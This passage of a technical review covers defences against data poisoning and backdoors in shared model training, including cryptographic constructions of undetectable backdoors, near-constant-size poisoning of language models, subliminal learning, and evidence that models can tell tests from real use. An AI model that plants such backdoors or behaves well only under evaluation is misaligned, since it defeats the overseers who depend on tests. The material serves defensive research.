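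In a longer run, a source could also build up credit. If its past updates fixed ten more mistakes than they made, it would take 33 hostile updates instead of 11 to push the slowest of the three averages to the limit. But building that record would take hundreds of useful updates, which would help the model more than the attack then harmed it. The tactic is more dangerous when a source can earn its rating easily or when the attack causes harm that the score doesn't measure. A validator can stop sources from building up credit by keeping the average from falling below zero, but it must then raise the limit slightly to avoid removing more honest sources.

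Zhang and colleagues judge each round separately instead of using ratings. Their method requires at least two clients known to be honest, and the server uses the distance between those clients' gradients to decide which others are close enough to trust. The method did better than earlier defences on three datasets under changing attacks. It assumes that the attackers don't know how the server combines updates, and an open network may have no clients known to be honest.

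### Guarantees against attackers that adapt

Experiments measure harm only from attacks that someone has tried, while a certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm from any attack of a given kind. According to *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), earlier poisoning certificates covered only attackers that choose their poisoned examples in advance. The paper's framework covers an attacker that watches the whole training process and chooses each poisoned example in response.

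In their setting, the model learns from one example at a time, and each example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm the attacker gets from a model with parameters θ, and let θ′ be the model after the next update. The certificate uses a second function, λ, which anyone may choose. If

E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ) ≤ c

for every possible model and every example the attacker may send, then the average harm over a long run is at most c. The reason is that when the validator adds up this inequality over many rounds, the changes in λ cancel except for the first and last values, whose effect on the average disappears.

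One can think of λ as a measure of damage that an attacker has prepared but not yet caused. An attack like that of Pang and colleagues would raise λ during its quiet phase, so the inequality accounts for the preparation even while accuracy stays the same. It is hard to find a λ that gives a useful limit. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a full neural network. In their image-classification tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the harm from three simple attacks always stayed below the certified limit.

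The certificate also requires bounds on the examples an attacker may send. It limits a long-run average, so it allows a brief collapse, which could be disastrous just before release.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes a limit on how long an attack lasts, not on how much data it poisons. Its defence trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a majority vote of the most recent models. Suppose 24 models are each trained on a different month of data, and 20 give one answer while four give another. An attack that lasts seven months can change at most seven votes, so the original answer still wins by at least 13 to 11, no matter how many examples the attacker poisoned.

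They tested this on news headlines published over 71 months. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks lasting as long as six to nine months, with little loss of accuracy. The guarantee depends on reliable dates, since an attacker that could backdate its examples could reach every model. It also fails if the attacker is always present. If the adversary in the running example spread its 50 updates evenly over 24 periods, each period would contain about two, and all 24 models could be affected. The models must also be separate, because when every update builds on the last accepted model, early poison can affect every later one.

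A more general result seems to imply that adaptation hardly matters. Blanc and Valiant (2025), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an attacker that sees a sample before corrupting it with one that must choose its corruptions before the sample is drawn. Any method that works against the second attacker also works against the first if it collects a larger sample and uses only a random part of it. The attacker then can't know which records the method will use.

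The larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size. A method that needs 10,000 examples would need 10¹⁶, before other factors, so the result is mainly theoretical. Blanc and Valiant also prove that some increase is unavoidable. For one estimation task, the number of examples must rise roughly from √m to m, where m is the number of possible values. Their attacker adapts to a single sample, so the theorem does not cover the adversary in the running example, which watches decisions and changes its behaviour over 1,000 rounds.

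### Checkpoints and rollback

No defence catches every slow attack in time, so a validator also needs a way to undo damage. It can periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and return to an earlier one when it discovers harm, a step called rollback.

Choosing which checkpoint to restore is harder. If the validator has a new test that exposes the harm, and the harm persisted once it appeared, a binary search can find the round where it appeared in about ten tests for 1,000 versions. But the attack may have begun long before the harm became visible. After the attack by Pang and colleagues, the search would identify the clean trigger batch. Going back one step would restore 82% accuracy but leave the model as fragile as it was before that batch. A safe checkpoint would be at least 1,000 steps older.

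The validator therefore needs a record, for every model version, of the previous version, each update and its source, and the weight the update received. When a source turns out to be hostile, the validator can look up its first accepted update and restore the version before it. Without this record, the validator can only guess how far back to go. A log of accepted submissions isn't enough if the validator combines many updates in each round, because an update's effect depends on its weight.

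The longer an attacker goes undetected, the more work a rollback destroys. In the running example, the adversary sends one update every 20 rounds. If the validator removes it after four hostile updates, the first of them is about 60 rounds old. If the validator removes it after 11, the first is 200 rounds old. If nobody notices until the end of the run, returning to a clean checkpoint would mean going back to about round 20 and discarding nearly all the honest work.

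The validator could try to save that work by reapplying the stored honest updates to the clean checkpoint, without the hostile ones. This takes little computation if it has kept the updates, but the result is not the model that honest training would have produced. The sources computed those updates for models that already contained the damage, and some of the updates repaired it. These repairs may correct for faults that the clean model doesn't have. The validator would have to screen the rebuilt model again, and an exact reconstruction would require the honest sources to recompute every later update.

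Wang and Feizi suggest combining their defence with methods that trace poisoned examples after an attack succeeds. This would make a patient attack less worthwhile, because the attacker would have to keep it up for months to gain an effect that the defender could soon undo.

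## Harm that the held-out data does not show

Suppose an update makes the model misbehave on one input in 100,000. The probability that the validator's 10,000 held-out examples contain no such input is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

About nine times out of ten, the held-out data contains no affected input, so the score is the same as it would have been without the misbehaviour. The validator would need about 300,000 examples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected input.

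Drawing one of the affected inputs in the held-out sample would not be enough to reject the update, because it adds a single mistake and the validator's threshold is 50. The true error rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, a thousandth of the tolerance, so the validator would accept the update even if it measured the error rate exactly. The harm is serious only if these rare mistakes matter far more than ordinary ones, and an average error rate counts all mistakes equally.

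Using fresh data in every round does little to expose a harmful update once the validator has accepted it. Ten million examples over 1,000 rounds would include about 100 affected inputs. But the validator compares each update with the current model, and after it accepts the harmful update, both models in every later comparison misbehave on the same inputs, so the comparison shows no difference. If the validator checked the current model's mistakes directly, it would have to distinguish those 100 from the million or so that a 90% accurate model makes anyway.

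All this assumes that affected inputs turn up naturally, but an attacker who chooses the trigger can make sure they don't. If the trigger is a random string of 16 lowercase letters, there are about 4.4 × 10²² possibilities, and a validator testing a billion a second would need 1.4 million years to try them all. Ordinary text will practically never contain the trigger, however much of it the validator collects.

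### Rare but natural inputs

Some triggers are rare but natural inputs. By 2020, simple defences such as limiting the size of each update had largely stopped the known backdoor attacks on federated learning. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) got past these defences in *Attack of the Tails* by choosing targets from the edge of the data distribution. They call a set of examples p-edge-case if each input has a probability of at most p, for some small p above zero. They exclude inputs with zero probability because a filter on the deployed model's inputs can detect those more easily.

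They built such sets for five tasks. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them as trucks. For handwritten digits, they took sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records and labelled them as ones. The other sets contained photographs of people in certain traditional clothes, positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens. A person could easily label most of these inputs correctly, but the original datasets contained none of them.

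The weakest attacker could only change its own training data. A stronger attacker could send any model, but kept it within a fixed distance of the shared model to avoid looking unusual. The strongest also enlarged its update to cancel out the honest updates. A hostile share of 0.5% to 1% of participants was enough. In the tests against defences, the attacker took part in one round in ten.

Attackers that could send any model got past all five defences tested when they tuned their attack carefully. Krum, a rule for combining updates, strengthened the attack because it sometimes ignored the honest updates and kept the hostile one. But Krum stopped the attacker that could only change its data.

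None of the five defences scored updates on held-out data, but doing so probably would not have helped. The attackers trained their models to stay accurate on ordinary images, and CIFAR-10's test set has no Southwest planes. A validator could score such planes as a separate subgroup, but only if someone had thought of them beforehand.

Honest participants sometimes have correctly labelled edge-case images. The attack weakened when some of them held such images of Southwest planes, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of all the edge-case images. But Krum also rejected these participants' updates. In one experiment, ten honest participants had such images and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another, it rejected an honest participant with 588 correctly labelled photographs of a different airline's planes, and the model went on misclassifying those planes.

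Wang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a neural network differs anywhere from a given function is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. This is a worst-case result, and we can infer little from it about how hard it is to find a typical backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Two years later, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave a much stronger result. It describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company has kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

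A backdoor here is a pair of algorithms. The first produces a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a tiny advantage over guessing. Undetectability depends on the examiner's access. An examiner with query access can only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with full access also sees every weight and the training data.

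The construction for query access uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can forge a signature with the public key alone.

1. The attacker generates both keys and adds a signature check to an existing classifier.
2. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
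3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input, the classifier gives its original answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants.
5. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and writes the signature into the input's least noticeable digits.

This backdoor can be added to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which the limits on adaptive queries also assume. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure, including held-out testing, can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. A validator that could find such an input with non-negligible probability could also forge signatures. Using fresh examples, testing more of them, or choosing them more carefully therefore doesn't help. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones either.

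The construction makes no effort to hide the signature check from somebody who reads the weights. For full access, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker first picks a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the classifier's decision flips.

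To detect the attack, an examiner would have to distinguish the attacker's vectors from normally distributed ones. This is the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means detecting that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction.

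In both cases the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A mathematical proof that the company ran the right program would not protect the bank unless the bank also controlled the randomness.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first of these two constructions with standard Python libraries and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. This is good evidence that the attack needs no special tools, but weaker evidence that it is undetectable, because a better test might find a difference. Only the theorem rules out better tests, and they did not try to reproduce the hardness argument behind it.

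Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged whatever the loss function. In a shared training run this would reveal the attacker, because honest participants could no longer improve the model. The danger is more realistic for a buyer who fine-tunes a finished model only briefly.

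### Deeper networks

These results are for networks with one layer of random cosines, which nobody deploys in applications such as self-driving cars. Their practical relevance depends on how far they extend to other networks. Three papers from 2026 go further in different ways.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove the strongest kind of undetectability. Their networks may have many layers but must meet three conditions:

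- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a random matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries follow a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixels of an image.

The attacker picks a random vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, A(x + z) is then nearly the same as Ax, so the rest of the network gives nearly the same output for both. The distribution of backdoored networks differs from that of honest networks by order √(m/n), ignoring logarithms. No test can distinguish the two with a larger advantage, even with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights. A held-out score is one such test, so the backdoor can barely affect it.

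This backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than the one in the bank example. It makes two different inputs look alike to the network, which could hide a change that a system ought to notice, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a label. It also doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, because a later layer has to reduce their data to a few classes, which breaks the second condition.

The demonstration used an embedding model, which turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels (n) to 256 values (m), so √(m/n) is 0.57, which is a very weak limit on detection. A layer with a million inputs and a thousand rows would lower it to 0.03, before constants and logarithmic factors.

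The backdoor still relies on lattice assumptions to keep anyone else from finding such pairs of inputs. In tests on matrices with 100 columns, the planted vector gave an output of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 construction with cosines lacks this protection, because somebody without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than the attacker's own. The backdoor then gives its owner no special power, but the bank is still vulnerable.

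In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Such a model has one fixed set of weights, so there is no distribution of honest models to compare it with. They create a distribution by adding random noise to the original weights, and prove that telling the backdoored model from these noisy copies is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor trigger worked more than 93% of the time.

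However, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A validator that tolerates a one-point drop would probably reject all of these models as updates to the clean original. Someone who downloads the finished model has no original to compare it with, so they would not see the loss.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that honest training does not produce weights with added noise, so hiding among such weights proves less than it seems to. Their own attack looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that already separates two classes, and strengthens it in a single layer. An optimised trigger then pushes an input along that direction and into the wrong class. Accuracy hardly changed in either network they tested, so this attack would pass the score check, but the claim that it is undetectable is only a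 conjecture.

| Construction | Networks covered | Who cannot detect it | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | any classifier | efficient examiners with query access | one-way functions |
| Random cosines (2022) | one hidden layer | efficient examiners with full access | lattice problems |
| Random ReLU units (2022) | one hidden layer | efficient examiners with full access | sparse PCA |
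| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, with a frozen random first layer | anyone, up to about √(m/n) | no hardness assumption |
| Choudhary and colleagues | pre-trained image classifiers | efficient examiners with full access, if noisy copies count as clean | sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer | efficient examiners with full access | unproved conjecture |

All of these attackers modify the weights, the program or its random numbers. A source that can only contribute training data has much less freedom.

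### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors triggered by a rule, such as a writing style, rather than one fixed phrase. An endless number of inputs can satisfy such a rule, so blocking the known triggers is useless and the defender needs the rule itself. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could install a rule that nobody else can work out, as in backdoors built on digital signatures.

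If information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples. Training produces a model that recognises triggers by learning the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy.

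Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters support this. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and one of two rules determined which were triggers. The first rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples on each side, the attacker's models recognised new triggers and non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Under this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's had memorised much of their training data. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, style or word statistics, the defender again did about as well as the attacker.

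This result doesn't amount to detection, because the defender starts with labelled triggers. The validator in the running example has no triggers in its held-out data. Kaneko says the result covers only reconstruction, not finding out whether a backdoor exists, producing a first trigger or removing the behaviour. The validator would get examples from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or from an investigation after an attack. A handful may not be enough. With ten trigger examples of the single-position rule, the defender's accuracy was no better than chance, and with 100 it was at most 59%.

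A defender can sometimes get examples from the model itself through trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that produce the bad output. Kaneko tried this with triggers that required several phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the examples it produced were as useful as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. Kaneko also gave the search the attacker's chosen output as its target, which a validator with no reason to suspect an attack wouldn't know.

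The theorem does not cover attackers who also optimise the text or images of their examples against a secret key. A validator that accepts only data and trains the model itself is therefore much safer than one that accepts weights, but not completely safe.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if detecting a backdoor is impossible, a validator might still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old idea about unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers, wrapping round at a fixed n, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user can pick a random number u and ask the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two answers. After several attempts with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even though the user never finds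 out which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same method works on a suspect model when the true labels have enough structure. For example, suppose the true labels are a linear function of n inputs, which are spread evenly over a known convex region. The defender labels a point x\* as follows.

1. It draws two random points on a straight line with x\*, in such a way that each one on its own looks like an ordinary random input.
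2. It asks the suspect model for the values at those two points.
3. It extends the line through the two values to x\*.
4. It repeats this with new points and takes the median.

The attacker may have corrupted the model at x\* and everywhere near it, but the defender rarely queries the model there. This also gives the method an advantage over adding noise to inputs and averaging the answers, which only removes backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

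The method needs a precise model because its basic version can multiply the model's errors by 20n, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the model must be accurate to 0.0005 units almost everywhere to give an answer accurate to one unit. A second version does better if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the error grows much faster as the degree rises.

Goldwasser and colleagues also cover some functions of on-off inputs, including those that depend on only a few inputs and those that a shallow decision tree can express. These are sums of a few simple patterns with large weights. The defender uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from its own labelled data. The attacker's choices have practically no effect on the result.

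A validator uses held-out data here only to check that the model is accurate on average, as the methods require. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, where ε is the allowed error. The methods' security depends on the assumption that the true labels are close to a function of the right kind. Nobody has shown this for street photographs or ordinary text, so the methods are promising but unproven for most models that validators screen.

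### Language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed almost the same across these sizes, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

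The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of it that had to be poisoned was about 43 times smaller. For example, 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.008% of the smallest dataset and 0.0002% of the largest. A validator that inspected a random sample of the largest dataset would almost certainly miss them, and a rule that rejects any source supplying more than 1% of the data would not catch them either.

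Poisoned data can also look entirely harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A language model is told to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Others have since reproduced it in a Gemma model.

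Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The original results are hard to explain because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But even a limited effect matters to someone who screens batches of data, since neither reading the numbers nor scoring the model on a different task would reveal the trait.

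A trigger could be a phrase, but it could also be any sign that the model is in real use rather than being tested. A held-out test would then show only good behaviour. Language models seem to have the information needed to make this distinction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal activations differ between tests and real use, although nobody had trained them to distinguish the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it examined. A linear classifier using the activations at the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

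That is some way from perfect, and a model that represents the difference between testing and real use does not necessarily act on it. If it does, its behavior on the held-out data could be better or worse than its behavior in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The risk is probably greatest with artificial test cases. Held-out examples taken from real requests give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, as long as the validator presents them the way users do.

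### Evidence other than scores

A validator can examine the model directly. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for the smallest input change that makes the model predict each class, and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. Newer detectors run similar searches on the network's internal activations. These methods work best on simple triggers confined to one patch of an image. When Choudhary and colleagues tried three of these methods on their own backdoors, the average advantage over guessing was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection.

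Repairing a model without first identifying the backdoor has worked little better. Eggen and colleagues tried five defences on their backdoor, including Neural Cleanse, removing parts of the network that clean data doesn't use, and adding noise to the weights. None removed it without making the model useless. Both groups tested attacks they had designed to be hard to find, so these figures don't show how inspection performs against a less careful attacker. Even so, a clean result from a detector should count for little when the source had full control of the weights.

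Records of where data came from provide evidence that the data itself does not. In the experiment with number sequences, nothing in the numbers looks suspicious, but a record showing that an untrusted model wrote them would be a reason to leave them out. Once one harmful example is found, the validator can also use these records to decide what other data to distrust. But the records identify who supplied the data without showing whether it is harmful, and like the origin check in the hospital experiment, they depend on honest declarations.

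A validator can ask for similar evidence about the training, since cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran an agreed program on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper lists the drawbacks: producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, the random numbers must come from a trusted process, and the method suits a customer buying computing power much better than one paying for expertise.

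Certified training limits how much any one source can affect the model, without having to judge the sources. One way is to extend Wang and Feizi's vote between models trained on different months by dividing the data by source instead of by month. If 24 models each learn from a separate group of sources, a source confined to one group can change only one vote. This limit holds for every input, including those with a trigger that no one has seen, and no held-out score can guarantee that.

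The guarantee depends on how well the groups are separated. If an adversary's 50 identities are assigned to the 24 groups at random, they will reach about 21 of them. Each model also learns from only about 4% of the data. If the findings of Souly and colleagues carry over to models this small, poisoning a model takes about the same number of documents whatever the size of its dataset. An attacker would then have to supply that number to at least 12 groups to threaten a unanimous answer. This is roughly twelve times the effort, which makes an attack harder but not prohibitively so.

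Differentially private training limits the influence of each record. If the privacy parameter is γ, k records together can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most e^(kγ). With γ at 0.01, a single document can raise the probability by at most about 1%, but 500 documents could raise it up to 148-fold. A smaller γ requires more noise, which reduces accuracy most on the kinds of input the model has seen least often. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Wang and colleagues added noise to the combined model, though less than a formal guarantee requires. The noise weakened the backdoor but also lowered overall accuracy, and accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on other aeroplanes.

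## Building and testing a complete screening procedure

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a full procedure for deciding which changes an AI agent may keep. Lonkar tested the procedure's statistics in a simulation but did not try the procedure on a real agent. Several of its rules also suit the running example, where the validator needs several partial protections because its 10,000 held-out examples are too few to guarantee the one-point tolerance against an adaptive adversary.

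### Who may submit, and what

The validator admits 20 organisations whose identity it has verified and lets each send one update every 20 rounds. A single hostile organisation then controls 5% of the updates, and it can't avoid the per-source limits by creating new identities. The remaining risk is that somebody hacks an approved organisation or that several of them cooperate.

Each update is a batch of at most 200 labelled examples. The validator trains on them itself, with its own code and random numbers, which rules out backdoors that require control of the weights. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that limiting how much data each participant contributes was highly effective against data poisoning meant to lower overall accuracy. But 50 updates can together contain 10,000 examples, which could be enough for a backdoor.

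A federated validator has to accept weights or gradients, but it can limit their size. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate a round. If the updates are code edits, Lonkar recommends fixed checks on permissions, network access and computing resources, which an update must pass whatever its score.

### Dividing the held-out data

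The validator divides its examples at random into three parts:

- a working set of 6,000, which scores every update
- a periodic check of 2,000, which it uses after every 100 rounds
- a sealed reserve of 2,000, which it uses once, before release.

The working set is the largest because it has to support 1,000 decisions. The reserve gives the most trustworthy result because nobody has learned anything from it. In an experiment from *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker made 8,000 queries to an audit set of 200 examples. The attacker exceeded the permitted gap in all 20 runs when the audit set returned a plain score for every query, but in none of 20 when it released only a single result.

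A log should record every use of each part of the data. If the final model fails on the reserve and the validator changes the model in response, the next attempt needs new examples. Dividing the data also makes each score less precise. With 2,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points.

### Score, threshold and reference

An update's score is the net number of mistakes it adds on the working set, compared with the current model. The validator rejects an update that adds more than 30 mistakes, or half a percentage point, or that changes correctness on more than 2% of inputs. If each update changed correctness on 2% of inputs, the validator would reject about three of the 950 harmless updates, and an update that lowered accuracy by one percentage point would have a 0.3% chance of passing.

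At each periodic check, the validator compares the current model with a reference, the best model from any earlier check. It stops the run if the current model is more than two points worse. If the two models disagree on 10% of the data, chance alone would stop the run about once in 400 checks. Because permitted losses add up whenever the reference changes, Lonkar allows a change only after a direct test of the new reference against the old one.

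A validator that screens an AI agent's code edits can instead require strong evidence of improvement, as in the REUSE rule developed by Sun and colleagues. REUSE counts the test cases that only the new version passes and those that only the old version passes, and it promotes the new version if chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Like other reuse rules, it divides the permitted chance of error among all possible decision histories.

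In the REUSE experiments, agents tuned a classifier of forest types, with 30 runs at each of two evaluation-set sizes. Up to 20.7% of promotions under other methods were false, but none were under REUSE, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. However, REUSE misses small gains. By its formula, with 10,000 examples, 2% disagreement and eight candidates a round, a candidate in round 200, after ten promotions, must be about 1.8 points better to have a good chance of passing. Most honest updates in the running example would fail that test.

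### What sources learn, and when

Every 100 rounds, the validator publishes the new model and tells each source which of its own five updates passed. This delay gives an adversary only ten chances to adapt. It has little effect on honest sources because they send data and don't need the latest model to prepare it. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on improving the software around AI agents, gives a limit on how much different kinds of feedback can reveal. With 6,000 examples, a list of those whose outcome changed could reveal about 9,500 bits, far more than a verdict or even an exact score.

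*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that even one-bit comparisons let a source inflate its score if the submitted programs can recognise individual test items. Accepting only data makes this harder because the source can't write the program, but the source could still try to teach the model to recognise items.

### Budgets

A source that collects three rejections is suspended until the validator has reviewed its data. An honest source whose updates are harmless has about a one in 2,000 chance of reaching that limit over 50 updates. The limit also makes the boosting attack impractical, because the attack relies on guesses that fail about half the time.

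At each periodic check, the validator also adds up the net mistakes from each source's updates. It suspends a source if its total after t updates exceeds 44√t, which is four standard deviations of the total for harmless updates. Reviewing suspensions matters because an honest source with unusual data might lower the score by 0.3 points with each update, and the validator would suspend it at the second check.

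The validator replaces the working set after a total of ten rejections and suspensions. With 95% probability, no update that truly loses more than about 2.8 points will pass before then, even if all the sources share what they learn. This bound comes from the same kind of count as for other reuse rules. One hostile source can use up only a few of the ten, but three or four together could use up all ten and force the validator to pay for 6,000 new labels.

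### Release and records

Before release, the validator retrains the model three times, each time leaving out one of the three sources with the worst totals, and compares the resulting models on the periodic-check data. It then scores the final model on the sealed reserve. If the model passes, the validator offers it to a small share of users until it has handled 300,000 requests. That is enough to trigger most faults that affect one request in 100,000, though someone still has to notice the bad answer.

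The validator also keeps the records that a rollback requires, including the random seed for each training step. With these records, a copy of the model saved every 100 rounds is enough to rebuild any version. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used stored updates to identify hostile participants and to estimate what the model would have been without them. This raised accuracy from about 9% to 90% on a simple digit-recognition task, and the method took at most a twentieth as much computation as retraining. But as Lonkar points out, returning to an earlier model can't reverse actions an agent has already taken in the outside world.

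### Three attacks on the procedure

Suppose one of the 20 approved organisations is hostile. The table follows three strategies it might use.

| Step | One point of damage per update | 0.1 points per update | Backdoor in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working set | rejects nearly all | accepts about 49 of 50 | accepts |
| Rejection budget | suspends the source | rarely has any effect | no effect |
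| Running totals | not needed | limit the damage to about five points | no effect |
| Periodic check | not needed | misses it if honest progress is larger | no effect |
| Retraining without the source | not needed | exposes most of the damage | no effect unless the trigger is in the data |
| Sealed reserve | not needed | misses it if the model has still improved | no effect |
| Limited release | not needed | unlikely to show it | shows it only if the trigger occurs |
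| Records | identify the source | allow retraining without it | help after somebody finds the trigger |

The procedure stops a source of plainly harmful updates almost immediately. If each update lowers the score by one point, the source has about a 1% chance of getting any accepted before its third rejection.

Slow damage can add up to much more. Without budgets or running totals, the adversary's best strategy would be to send updates that each lose about 0.4 points, for a loss of about 14 points over the run. The rejection budget lowers the maximum expected damage to about eight points, and the running totals lower it to five. To do five points of damage, the adversary has to add about six mistakes per update, which brings its total to nearly 310. An honest source's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 77, so the hostile source will almost certainly be among the three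 that the validator tests by retraining. Retraining without its data would produce a five-point improvement, about seven times the standard deviation of the measurement. Total damage below about two points would probably go undetected.

A few hundred ordinary examples with a trigger can be enough to plant a backdoor that passes every test. A vote among models trained on separate groups of sources would reduce this risk.

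### Signs of failure

One sign is a widening gap between accuracy on the working set and accuracy on the other two parts. For a model that is right about 90% of the time, the gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a gap above 2.3 points needs an explanation. The most likely one would be that the examples themselves leaked, because verdicts reveal so little under this procedure. If accuracy falls on all three parts, the model has become worse. If it holds on all three but users see more errors, the held-out data no longer resembles what users send.

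Many narrow acceptances suggest that sources are aiming at the threshold or that the validator's data do not match theirs. Harmless updates add between 15 and 30 mistakes about 8% of the time, so about 80 narrow acceptances in a run of 1,000 updates are normal. If one source has unusually many, that source is more likely to be the cause. An honest source would have about four among its 50 updates, and the chance of twelve or more is about one in a thousand. The patient adversary in the example would have about ten, so this count alone would not identify it.

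Some gains disappear when the validator retrains with a new random seed or a fresh agent rebuilds the method from a short description. When this happens, the original gain may have come from luck or from details of the working set.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) advises operators to watch for unusual variation in performance between rounds and unexplained losses of accuracy, since many attacks that look strong in papers cause one or the other.

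### Testing the procedure before relying on it

Published tests of defences are often too easy. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning:

- About 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to poison even without a defence.
- About half gave all participants similar data, which makes hostile updates easier to spot.
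- About 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels.
- Only 4% reported results for individual participants.

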